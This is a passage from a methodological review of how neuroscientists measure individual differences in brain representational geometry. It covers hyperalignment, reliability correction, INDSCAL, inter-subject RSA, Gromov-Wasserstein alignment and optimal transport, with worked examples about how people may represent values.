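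Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a disagreement about values. Forty people listened to the same 15-minute story, which allowed two interpretations. Half had received background information favouring one interpretation, and half information favouring the other. The two groups understood the story equally well but interpreted it differently. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify a new listener's group from activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in following stories and in self-generated thought.

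| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 0.72 |
| Response shared by all listeners (*k* = 3) | 0.54 |
| What remained after removing that shared response | 0.70 |
| What remained (after removing 10 shared dimensions), reduced to the part shared within each group | 0.82 |

Chance was 0.5, so the response shared by all 40 people carried almost no information about how they had understood the story. The remainder, which a researcher interested only in the shared response would throw away, did carry that information. The last figure may be a little too high because Chen and colleagues tried several numbers of dimensions, and 40 people is a small sample for a classifier. Still, the difference between the shared response and the remainder is large.

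*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to 40 image-recognition networks, ten for each combination of two architectures and two sets of images. Networks of the same design develop different internal activity when they start from different random weights, much as two brains differ. In the simpler architecture, a shared response explained 91% and 89% of the variance in the last layer before the output for the two sets of images. It explained less in earlier layers and in the larger architecture, which suggests that some of those networks had learned different geometries. Lu and colleagues also proved that two sets of patterns have identical similarity matrices exactly when both are rotations of one underlying set, which links alignment directly to RSA.

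### Free linear maps

Linear regression is not limited to rotations. It can use any matrix *W* that brings *AW* close to *B*, so it can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix voxels in any proportion. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* describes neural code converters, a family of pairwise methods that convert one person's activity pattern into another's for the same content. Researchers also use regression to map many people's data into one common space. MindEye2, a system for decoding what people saw from their brain activity, does this with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to limit overfitting.

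A free linear map can remove a real difference completely. Sending each of A's points (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*/4, *x*) reproduces C's readings exactly by shrinking the distance between fairness and loyalty from 4 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the fit would conclude that A and C are the same.

The problem gets worse with realistic numbers of voxels. Ten values evoke ten patterns, and in a patch with 610 vertices a linear map can almost always send any ten patterns exactly onto any other ten. A perfect fit would then be no evidence that two people organize values alike. Researchers have to fit the map on some items and test it on others. Even then, a good result shows only that one person's responses contain the information needed to predict the other's, not that the distances between patterns agree. That is enough for some purposes, such as using maps between animals (inter-animal transforms)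 to set a standard for models.

A more flexible method doesn't necessarily predict better. Haxby and colleagues report that canonical correlation analysis, a flexible method that doesn't preserve distances, performed worse than hyperalignment unless the researchers constrained it to be close to a rotation. Relaxing strict rotation slightly did help. *Duala* (2026) raises the related concern that projecting people into a shared space can distort the arrangement of categories for people added later. Near-rotations work best, which suggests that people's geometries are mostly similar for the films and pictures in these studies. This is weaker evidence about values, on which people may differ more.

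### Does alignment erase individuality?

Feilong and colleagues tested whether a procedure designed to make brains more alike can still be useful for studying how they differ. Their participants were 20 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. They built the template from 11 other people, learned each participant's transformation from the first half of the film, and looked for individual differences only in the second half.

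For each small patch of cortex, they measured how similar each of the 190 pairs of participants was during the third quarter of the film, and again during the last quarter. They then correlated the two sets of 190 similarities. A high correlation means that the same people resembled each other both times, so the differences between them are reliable. The averages over all patches were:

| Basis of comparison | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment |
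|---|---|---|
| Responses over time | 0.540 | 0.693 |
| Functional connectivity | 0.799 | 0.861 |
| Representational geometry | 0.472 | 0.601 |
| Responses over time, patch average only | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| Responses over time, fine pattern only | 0.415 | 0.660 |

Hyperalignment made people more similar overall, but the differences that remained were more reliable, especially in fine-grained patterns. Reliability rose most in the prefrontal cortex and fell slightly in visual and auditory areas, where it had been high. Feilong and colleagues think people represent much the same information in those areas and differ mainly in where it is located, so removing differences in location leaves mostly noise.

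Reliable differences between people's brain responses may not reflect differences in how they think. Both quarters came from the same scanning session, so someone who was sleepy or moved a lot might have looked unlike the others in both. The choice of alignment also affects which people appear similar. For representational geometry, similarities between people correlated at only 0.365 across the two kinds of alignment, partly because neither set of similarities is perfectly reliable.

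Stronger evidence comes from linking the remaining differences to something measured outside the scanner. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) predicted the general intelligence of 876 people, a single score based on ten cognitive tests, from the connectivity of each of 360 brain regions. They always tested the predictions on families left out of the training data. The coarse measure was a region's average connectivity with each other region, and the fine-grained measure was the vertex-by-vertex pattern around those averages.

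| Average share of variance in intelligence explained | During tasks | At rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse connectivity | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| Fine-grained, without hyperalignment | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| Fine-grained, with hyperalignment | 27.3% | 19.8% |

Fine-grained connectivity with hyperalignment did better than coarse connectivity in all 360 regions. Feilong and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections within each region, so alignment could not move information into or out of it. The improvement over unaligned data must therefore come from matching the patterns, and it is hard to explain if alignment destroys individual differences. But the result concerns cognitive ability and connectivity, so it is unknown whether differences in how people represent values would survive alignment equally well.

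Hyperalignment removes some real differences between people. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* reports that it lowered the heritability of connectivity profiles by 39% to 41% in the response-based version and by 18% to 20% in the connectivity-based version. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that is due to genes. The location of a function in the brain seems to be partly inherited, and alignment is meant to remove differences in location. The loss matters to a geneticist but probably much less to someone asking whether two people see loyalty and fairness as related.

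### When people's geometries differ

Even a pure rotation can mislead when two people have different geometries. Researchers usually subtract each voxel's average before aligning, but the example of A and C left this step out. When it is included, the best rotation is about 109 degrees instead of 90, and A's fairness, freedom and loyalty land 1.3, 0.4 and 1.7 units from C's. All three values then seem to differ, although the distance between fairness and freedom is the same for A and C, and only loyalty is placed differently. The distance matrices show more clearly where the two people differ. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment works directly from those matrices, pairing up items using only the distances within each person.

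A template has a similar weakness, because it suits the people whose data were used to build it. *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates* finds advantages in building templates from people of similar age. A template built mostly from people who share a moral outlook might also fit others less well.

A rotation can also hide disagreement that distances don't capture. The two people described earlier rated free speech and public order in opposite ways. A brain region that tracks approval might read +4 for free speech and −4 for public order in one of them, and the reverse in the other. The distance between the items is 8 in both people, and a reflection turns one person's readings into the other's. Aligning the two people on these items would make their readings identical, even though they disagree completely.

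### What people would need to see

Learning the alignment from separate material avoids this last problem. If the two people respond alike to a film about other topics, those responses determine the orientation of the space, and their opposite reactions to free speech remain visible.

Responses to ten values, once centred, span at most nine dimensions. In a patch of 610 vertices, they therefore leave the rotation that matches one person's responses to another's undetermined in at least 601 dimensions. Films supply over a thousand different moments, but the film has to engage the right concepts. Haxby and colleagues report that transformations learned from films carry over to other experiments, while those learned from a few controlled stimuli generally do not.

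Length alone isn't enough, because a distinction can explain much of the variation in responses to one set of stimuli and little in another. In the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, the contrast between more and less animate things accounted for over 50% of the variance in responses to pictures of animals and objects, but only 6% in responses to a film. Fairness might likewise account for little of the response to an adventure film. The alignment would then be poorly determined along the directions that matter most for values, and a model with few shared dimensions might leave those directions out.

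*Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (Han, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable design for matching brain responses. The researchers aligned the responses of 23 people using half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, then measured their responses to 90 short clips of everyday actions, such as people eating or talking together. Separately, participants arranged the clips by how similar they were in social content and in purpose. Together, these judgments explained up to 22% of the variance in the brain geometries, compared with 12% for judgments of the people, objects and scenes shown, and 7% for the meanings of words describing the clips. Social meaning therefore measurably shapes brain geometry after alignment on an unrelated film. However, the clips were not required to divide viewers morally.

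To study values, researchers could align people's brain responses using films or stories in which characters keep promises, share things unequally, obey or defy authority and stand by their friends, then test the same people on separate scenarios about contested cases. Several films would be safer than one, since *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* found that both the similarity between viewers and its links to behaviour depend on the film. The paper suggests training the alignment on all films but one and checking it on the one left out, which would suit values well. The alignment scenes should show loyalty or fairness in ways that viewers understand alike, because a scene that divides viewers would build part of their disagreement into the alignment.

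## How can the differences between individual geometries be measured?

Two people's dissimilarity matrices can correlate weakly because the people disagree or because the measurements are noisy. Measuring each person more than once helps to separate the two, because researchers can compare how well a person's matrices correlate with each other and with other people's.

In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations* (2026), researchers trained decoders, programs that work out from brain activity what a person is looking at. Decoders trained on a person's first scanning session were 65.5% accurate on that person's second session, but decoders trained on other people were 42.2% accurate. Because the researchers matched voxels between people by position, part of this gap may come from differences in where activity occurs rather than how it is organized. Comparing distance matrices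 avoids that problem.

### Correcting for unreliability

Suppose each measured matrix is the person's true geometry plus random error. The reliability of the matrix, meaning the correlation between two separate measurements of the same person, is then the share of its variance that isn't error. Error shrinks the correlation between two people by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage, a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904:

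*r*(true) = *r*(measured) / √(reliability of person 1 × reliability of person 2)

If two people's matrices correlate at 0.3 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. Their true geometries share 36% of their variance, compared with 9% for the measured matrices.

The correction also distinguishes the two groups of twenty people that had the same noise ceiling. In both groups, two members' matrices correlate at 0.58 on average. In the noisy group, reliability is also 0.58, so the corrected correlation is 1. In the divided group, reliability is 1, so the correlation stays at 0.58.

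The formula assumes that errors are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Two measurements from a single session can share errors, such as those caused by drowsiness. Reliability then looks too high, the correction is too small, and people seem more different than they are. If everyone reads the words in the same order, people instead seem more alike than they are. The fMRI signal is slow, so responses to consecutive words overlap, and "fairness" and "loyalty" may seem close in every brain just because one followed the other. Separate sessions with different random orders reduce both problems.

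Low reliability also makes the correction unstable. With reliabilities of 0.1, a true correlation of 0.6 produces a measured one of 0.06. If chance raises that to 0.12, the corrected value is 1.2, which is impossible. Noise can also distort the distances before anyone compares two matrices. Diedrichsen and Shahbazi (2024) warn in *Bayesian inference for correlations between brain activity patterns* that the usual estimates of the correlation between two activity patterns are biased and unsuitable for statistical inference.

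More reliable measures aren't always better for studying disagreement. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) makes comparisons robust to noise and individual quirks by setting distances below one threshold to zero and distances above another to the maximum. If two people differ only in how far apart they place two values, and both distances are above the upper threshold, this removes their disagreement along with the noise.

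### Shared dimensions, personal weights

A corrected correlation measures how much two people differ but not in what respect. Individual-differences scaling (INDSCAL) describes how they differ by assuming that everyone uses the same few dimensions but that each dimension matters more to some people than to others. *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling* (Carroll and Chang, 1970) made the approach practical. Until then, researchers had usually averaged similarity data across people and treated their differences as random variation, according to Willem Heiser's 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society.

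In INDSCAL, person *i*'s distance between items *j* and *k* is

*dᵢ*(*j*, *k*) = √(Σₜ *wᵢₜ*(*xⱼₜ* − *xₖₜ*)²)

where *xⱼₜ* is the position of item *j* on dimension *t*, which is the same for everyone, and *wᵢₜ* is the weight that person *i* gives to that dimension. A weight of zero means that the person ignores it.

In the first example in this report, the positions are fairness (1, 1), freedom (4, 1), loyalty (4, 5) and security (1, 5). The horizontal axis might separate values that institutions guarantee (fairness and security) from values that individuals exercise (freedom and loyalty). The vertical axis might separate values that protect individuals from values that protect groups. Suppose one person weights the axes equally, and another gives the horizontal axis a weight of 4 and the vertical axis a weight of ¼, which doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones.

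| Pair | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and freedom | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 5 | 6.3 |
| Fairness and security | 4 | 2 |
| Freedom and loyalty | 4 | 2 |
| Freedom and security | 5 | 6.3 |
| Loyalty and security | 3 | 6 |

These two people place all four values in the same positions on the same two axes, and differ only in which axis they care about. Judged by RSA alone, they would seem to have almost nothing in common, because the two columns correlate at only 0.07. Persons A and C from the section on alignment also differ only in how they weight the axes, and their geometries match once A's second dimension has a weight of 1/16.

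To fit the model, Carroll and Chang converted each person's distances into scalar products, which have the form Σₜ *wᵢₜxⱼₜxₖₜ*. The positions *x* appear twice in this expression, which makes it awkward to solve, so they treated the two appearances as separate unknowns. If any two of the three sets of numbers (the weights and the two copies of the positions) are held fixed, the third can be found by ordinary linear regression. A computer can therefore solve for each set in turn and repeat the cycle until the values settle.

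In ordinary multidimensional scaling, a researcher can rotate the map freely because rotation leaves the distances unchanged. INDSCAL largely removes this freedom, since stretching a space along one pair of axes produces different distances from stretching it along another. If people's weights differ enough, the data determine the axes, and the researcher can interpret them as the dimensions people use.

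Averaging does less harm when people differ only in their weights. Averaging the two people's scalar products keeps the positions in their shared space but gives weights of 2.5 and 0.625, which neither person has.

Weights can stretch or shrink a dimension but can't move one item along it independently of the others. If one person thinks of loyalty as protecting friends and another thinks of it as protecting the nation, INDSCAL has to put loyalty somewhere in between or add another dimension. An older method, points-of-view analysis, allows for such cases by sorting people into types according to their matrices and drawing a separate map for each type. This would suit P and Q, who group freedom with different values. Carroll and Chang objected that this was little better than mapping each person separately, and that people's maps would surely have something in common. For values, the better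 choice depends on whether people disagree mostly about emphasis or about what the values mean. Researchers have since applied the related method of unfolding to values and have reweighted the features of an image similarity model for individual people.

### Are similar people alike in their brain responses?

Inter-subject RSA compares people instead of items. Suppose twenty people watch a film in a scanner and fill in a values questionnaire. The researcher makes a 20-by-20 table showing how similar each pair's brain responses are and another showing how similar their answers are, then correlates the 190 entries above the diagonal. A positive correlation means that people with similar values tend to have similar brain responses to the film. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses the same name for a different method, which correlates people's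 dissimilarity matrices to find the geometry they share.

*Idiosynchrony* (Finn, Glerean and colleagues, 2020) explains why the second table is useful. It divides a brain response into a part that everyone shares, a part specific to the person, and noise. Researchers can't separate the last two from a single viewing of a film. Repeating the film helps, but people may process it differently the second time. Linking the responses to a trait also helps, because random noise shouldn't make responses more alike among people with similar trait scores.

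The 190 pairs are not independent, since each person belongs to 19 of them. One restless participant could lower 19 entries at once, and a standard significance test would count these as 19 separate observations. Researchers therefore use a permutation test, often called a Mantel test. They shuffle the people in one table, moving each person's row and column together, and recompute the correlation thousands of times to see how often chance produces a correlation at least as high as the original. With four people there are only 24 possible orders, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 1/24, about 0.04.

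Researchers also have to decide what makes two people alike. Suppose participants rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 10:

| Ratings of the pair | Difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 9.5 |

In Finn and colleagues' nearest-neighbours model, similarity depends only on the difference between two people's trait scores, so two low scorers should be as alike as two high scorers. Their alternative, the Anna Karenina model, is named after the novel's opening line about happy families all being alike and each unhappy family being unhappy in its own way. In this model, similarity depends on the pair's mean score, so high scorers should resemble each other while each low scorer is different. *A Neural Signature of the Bias Toward Self-Focus* uses the mean of the two people's ranks in the same way. To test whether typical people are alike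 and atypical ones each differ, a researcher could replace the trait score with each person's closeness to the group average.

Neither model is obviously right for values. People who care strongly about tradition might respond alike because they share a tradition, or differently because their traditions differ. The mean-based model can detect either pattern, since the correlation would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

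Finn and colleagues compared the models using fMRI data from 184 people watching film clips. Because the sample included many twins and siblings, they divided it into two groups with no relatives within either group, and tested 268 brain regions in both. For working memory, 52 regions fit the Anna Karenina model at a 5% threshold in both groups, compared with about 0.67 expected by chance. Sixteen of them also passed a stricter threshold. Only two regions fit the nearest-neighbours model. High scorers responded alike, while low scorers differed from high scorers and from each other. *High performers demonstrate greater neural synchrony than low performers across behavioral domains* reports a similar tendency for a wider range of abilities.

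Noise can produce the same pattern. If low scorers paid less attention or moved more, their data would correlate less with everyone else's even if they represented the film in the same way. A few people can also account for a result. Finn and colleagues describe a study that found less similar brain responses among autistic viewers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers removed five individuals. In another study of autism, however, unusual responses recurred when the same person saw the film again, which suggests they were not just noise.

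For personality, a nearest-neighbours model based on people's totals for traits such as openness found no regions. A version that compared answers to each of the 60 questions found 16 regions, though only one passed the stricter threshold. This modest evidence suggests comparing people's whole profiles of answers to a values questionnaire rather than a single score such as the importance of tradition.

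The second table can also hold a direct measure of how people represent something. In *Idiosyncrasies in Internal Models Predict Individual Differences in Spatiotemporal Neural Processing*, participants drew what they considered the most typical scene in each of several categories. The researchers used deep-learning tools to turn the drawings into realistic images, then measured how similar these were between people. Participants with more similar images had more similar fMRI responses in parts of the occipital and prefrontal cortex. For values, the table could record how closely each pair of people agree in their similarity judgments.

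The table of brain similarities needs to be reliable as well. Han and Bonner (2025) checked this in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, using data from 43 people who watched four films. They used Procrustes alignment to find response patterns that each pair of people shared during some of the films, then measured how strongly those patterns covaried during a held-out film. Pairs who responded alike during half of the films tended to do so during the other half. This was true even for patterns beyond the hundredth, which explained very little of the variance. Pairs with similar brain responses also described the films similarly afterwards.

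Reliability limits how strong such a link can be. By the correction formula, brain similarities with a reliability of 0.5 can't be expected to correlate with behaviour above √0.5, or 0.71, even if the behaviour is measured perfectly. A strong shared response also makes differences harder to find, so Finn and colleagues suggest removing the group-average response before comparing people. A film relevant to the trait may also help, as *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses* reports for neuroticism.

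### Matching items without labels

Unlike RSA, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment pairs the items in two distance matrices without using their labels. It searches for the pairing that makes the distances in the two matrices agree best. The researcher then checks the labels to calculate the matching rate, which is the proportion of items that were paired with themselves.

The algorithm minimizes

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ*Γ*ⱼₗ*

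over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between items *i* and *j* for one person, *D*′*ₖₗ* is the distance between items *k* and *l* for the other, and Γ*ᵢₖ* is the weight with which the algorithm assigns item *i* to item *k*. The sum grows whenever the algorithm pairs *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* even though the two distances differ.

A high RSA correlation doesn't guarantee a correct match, as another invented pair of people shows:

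| Pair | One person | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and freedom | 1 | 1 |
| Loyalty and security | 2 | 2 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 8 | 10 |
| Fairness and security | 9 | 9 |
| Freedom and loyalty | 9 | 9 |
| Freedom and security | 10 | 8 |

The columns correlate at 0.95, mostly because both people put fairness near freedom and loyalty near security, with a wide gap between the two clusters. With the correct labels, two of the distances disagree by 2. But if the algorithm pairs each person's fairness with the other's freedom, and each person's loyalty with the other's security, all six distances agree perfectly. It therefore selects this pairing, and the matching rate is zero because the two people agree about the clusters but not about how the items are arranged within them.

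Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, found the same contrast in real data. They used pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours, and asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, early language models from OpenAI, rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. For comparison, the researchers computed distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. Because the algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution, they ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the pairing with the smallest mismatch.

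| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | RSA correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about 1.1% of the colours right. The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB were close, but GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours and LAB only four. The matching rate counts a near miss as a complete failure, which partly explains the low score of GPT-3.5, whose wrong matches, unlike LAB's, were often similar colours.

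Every human matrix in the study was an average over hundreds of people, so the 91.4% doesn't show how well GPT-4 would match any one of them. The results for colour blindness show that a difference in perception can make the matching fail even when the correlation is moderate. A later paper, *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), showed that structures from people with typical colour vision could be aligned with each other without labels, so the method works on human judgments when perception is similar.

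Other studies have found structures that match by category but not item by item. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* found this when comparing people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applied the method to neural networks and human judgments of objects. The researchers concluded that linguistic information was critical for precise matches, but that networks that learned without it could still capture the broad categories.

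Researchers sometimes adjust the similarity matrices before comparing them. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) gave the two sets of similarities the same overall distribution. This prevents differences in how people use a rating scale from distorting the comparison, but it also hides a real difference if one person sees all the items as more alike than another does.

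Schwartz's circle would be hard for the algorithm to match. If ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, rotating it by any number of steps or flipping it would leave the distances between values unchanged. Twenty pairings would fit equally well, and only one would match every value with itself. Real value circles are uneven, which helps, but the algorithm would have to rely on small irregularities that noise could easily change. A low matching rate for ten values would therefore be weak evidence of disagreement. Using many specific statements instead of ten broad values would probably work better.

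### Comparing what voxels respond to

Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, measured individual differences with encoding models. Twenty-four people listened to the same stories in a brain scanner for about two hours. For each voxel in each person's brain, the researchers fitted weights that showed how strongly the voxel responded to different features of word meaning. For example, a voxel that responded to words about family would have a high weight on that feature.

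Each person's voxels form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension per feature. Optimal transport finds the way to reshape this cloud into another with the least total movement. The target cloud contained the voxels of all the other participants, so the researchers didn't have to pair voxels between brains or average mismatched ones. The distance a voxel has to move indicates how unusual its response is, and the researchers can plot it at the voxel's location in the brain.

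With a single feature and normally distributed weights, the best map has a simple form:

*T*(*w*) = *m*(group) + [*s*(group)/*s*(person)] × (*w* − *m*(person))

where *m* is the mean weight and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is words about family, a person's weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the group's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Then *T*(*w*) = 2*w*. A voxel with a weight of 3 moves 3 units, while a voxel with a weight of 0 doesn't move at all. This person's brain responds less strongly to the feature, and the difference is greatest where the response is strong.

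Weights also determine the geometry that the encoding model predicts. A voxel's predicted response to a word is the sum of the word's features, each multiplied by the voxel's weight for that feature. Halving every voxel's weight on one feature therefore halves the distances along that feature, much as a low weight on a dimension shrinks distances in INDSCAL. But two people can have the same distances and different weights. The two people with opposite views of free speech and public order would have weights of opposite sign on a feature for each topic, and optimal transport could in principle detect this.

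Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues found systematic differences between listeners who had heard the same stories. The differences were largest in regions that represent social information. The researchers think that these regions combine what a person hears with their beliefs and experiences, so the differences may reflect cognitive traits. The Gallant Lab, which produced the study, says in its announcement that they do. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase praises the method highly in *Open reviews* (2025). But the claim about traits is a plausible guess because, as he notes, the study doesn't connect the differences to behaviour.

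Nastase also asks how reliable the weights are. The researchers could check this by fitting them separately to each half of the stories and seeing whether the same person's weights agree. He suggests repeating the analysis with a weaker model, such as one that uses only speech sounds. If the differences concern meaning, they should then shrink or appear in other regions.

He also asks about a technical step that could make noise look like individual differences. The researchers rescaled each voxel's weights according to how accurately those weights predicted the voxel's activity. Suppose a listener who moves their head a lot has the same true weights as the group in the example above, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the movement made the predictions worse and the researchers halved the weights as a result, the listener would appear to have a mean and standard deviation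 of 1. Head movement would then account for the whole difference in the example.

Another problem is that the method, as Nastase understands it, does not account for where voxels are in the brain. Shuffling the voxels in the target cloud would change nothing, and a voxel at the back of one brain could end up closest to a voxel at the front of another. Two people with the same mix of voxels in different places would therefore look alike. This is acceptable for studying how a whole brain organizes concepts. To compare a particular region, however, researchers would need to apply the method within that region, and Nastase asks whether it would work there.

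### Choosing a method

For values, the most useful first step is to measure each person twice, because with any of the other methods, noise can look like disagreement. Which method to use next depends on the data and the kind of difference the researcher expects.

| Method | Data needed | What counts as a difference | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation corrected for unreliability | Two independent measurements of each person on the same items | People agree less with each other than with themselves | Which items or dimensions they disagree about |
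| INDSCAL | Each person's distances between the same items | People give different weights to shared dimensions | A single item that someone places differently on a shared dimension |
| Inter-subject RSA | Responses to the same stimulus, plus a trait or behaviour, from many people | Brain responses differ in step with the trait or behaviour | Differences unrelated to the chosen trait or behaviour |
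| Gromov-Wasserstein alignment | Two distance matrices with many items and little symmetry | The best match pairs items with the wrong counterparts | Changes in distance too small to alter the match, and opposite preferences with the same distances |
| Optimal transport between feature weights | Long recordings from each person and a good model of the stimulus | A person's voxels have to move far to match the group's | Where in the brain each kind of voxel is, and anything the features leave out |

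## How much do people differ in how their brains organise concepts?

Any claim that people organize values differently needs a baseline, because people's representational geometries also differ for objects, films and ordinary words. The most informative studies of these differences measured each person more than once.

### Predicting a person's own judgments

In *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014) scanned people on two days while they looked at pictures of objects. Some objects were unfamiliar, and others had personal meaning, such as the participant's own car or bicycle. Participants also judged how dissimilar the objects were.

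Each person's brain geometry was stable from one day to the next and differed from other people's. This was true in the early visual cortex, which handles the first stages of vision, and in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognize objects. Random noise would not repeat on another day, so the differences were real. But they may have been unrelated to how people see the objects, since stable features of a person's anatomy or blood supply also affect a scan.

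The researchers therefore tested whether a person's brain geometry predicted that person's own judgments better than it predicted other people's. If Ana's brain matrix correlates at 0.30 with her own judgments and at 0.22, on average, with everyone else's, her *i*-index is the difference, 0.08. In the inferior temporal cortex, brain geometry predicted what was unique to each person's judgments of the personally meaningful objects, but not of the unfamiliar ones.

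Experience may explain the contrast. *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes* (2025) suggests that what people see over a lifetime shapes their visual systems, so a kitchen that looks typical to one person may look odd to another.

Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, ran the same kind of test on finer distinctions. They used 40 stock pictures, four from each of ten categories, and analysed brain data from 23 people. They say in their reporting form for the journal eLife that they chose this number to be similar to the 20 people in the 2014 study.

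Outside the scanner, participants arranged the four pictures in each category inside a circle, placing similar ones closer together. Each person's distances correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.69 on average, with individuals ranging from 0.54 to 0.81. People agreed more about the pairs that looked least alike (0.72) than about those that looked most alike (0.64).

To see how much of the disagreement was noise, Ferko and colleagues asked 30 other people to do the task twice, a week apart. The same person's two arrangements correlated at 0.84, while a person's first arrangement correlated at 0.68 with the mean of the other people's second ones. Because the 0.68 compares individuals with an average, it overstates how alike two people are. If all pairs of people are about equally alike, it implies a correlation of about 0.48 between two individuals. Dividing by 0.84 to correct for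 unreliability gives 0.57, so two people's true geometries would share about a third of their variance. This figure applies only to distances within categories. People would probably agree more about distances between categories, such as whether two apples are more alike than an apple and a chair.

In the scanner, activity in two neighbouring regions deep in the temporal lobe, the perirhinal cortex and the anterolateral entorhinal cortex, predicted a person's own judgments better than it predicted other people's. Activity in earlier visual regions also predicted people's judgments, but it predicted a person's own no better than anyone else's.

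In the same study, geometry in the perirhinal and entorhinal regions correlated with each person's own judgments, but not reliably with the group-average judgments. A researcher with only the averages might have concluded that these regions are unrelated to perceived similarity. The earlier visual regions did correlate with the averages, and also with a computer model of simple visual features.

Ferko and colleagues also compared brain matrices from odd-numbered and even-numbered scanner runs. In every region they examined, a person's matrices resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. This is a weaker test of stability than scanning people again on another day. Some of these regions did not predict anyone's judgments, so a person's geometry can be stable without predicting what they say.

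### Differences that last across weeks and films

In the decoding study described earlier, *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, participants looked at faces, places and objects in scans several weeks apart. With three categories, guessing would be right 33% of the time. Decoders trained on a person's own earlier session were 65.5% accurate, almost as accurate as decoders trained and tested within the second session (66.9%), so very little had changed between scans. Decoders trained on other people were 42.2% accurate, only nine points above chance. Accuracy stayed above chance even without the brain areas best known for responding to these categories.

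This rules out noise as the main cause of the gap. Differences in where activity occurs could still explain it, because the researchers paired voxels by position. The conference abstract gives no sample size. *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* reports a similar loss for nouns. Among the participants whose brain activity was easiest to decode, accuracy fell when the classifier learned from other people's data.

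Han and Bonner's film study matched people by their responses instead of by anatomy, so differences in location are a less likely explanation. Each film lasted roughly 7 to 12 minutes, and the final analysis covered 42 people. The researchers removed the effects of head movement, then tested whether the same pairs of people responded alike in separate halves of the films.

Han and Bonner also found that the similarities between people depended on which group of dimensions was compared. Two viewers could be similar in the strongest response patterns but differ in the weaker ones, so a map with two or three dimensions would miss much of how they differ.

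To test whether these differences mattered, Han and Bonner used a language model to turn each viewer's spoken recollection of a film into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Viewers with more similar brain responses had more similar recollections, both for dimensions 1 to 10 and for dimensions 11 to 100. When they controlled for how similar people's responses were voxel by voxel, the link for dimensions 11 to 100 disappeared in early visual areas but remained in higher-level ones. Fine-grained differences in higher-level areas therefore seem to be related to what people take from a film, though the analysis does not show what those differences were about.

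### Do people disagree more about abstract words?

According to one influential theory, people differ more in what they mean by abstract words than by concrete ones. Everyone learns what a hammer is from much the same sights and movements, but nobody can see or touch loyalty, so the senses do less to constrain what people mean by it.

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, found support for the theory. They studied 20 adults, using ratings of how 90 words relate to one another and scans of the brain activity each word evoked. In both the ratings and the scans, people differed more on more abstract words. The words were Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and included social and emotional concepts (Concepticon, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*).

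In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, with brain activity agreeing more between people for more abstract nouns. In three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 people, participants in a scanner rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. For each noun, the researchers calculated how closely the participants' activity patterns agreed, then correlated this agreement with how concrete the noun was. In the default mode network, the correlations were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38, so concreteness accounted for 42%, 21% and 14% of the variation in agreement. The correlations were also negative across the whole cortex, and they held after the researchers controlled for word length, word frequency and the age at which people learn each word.

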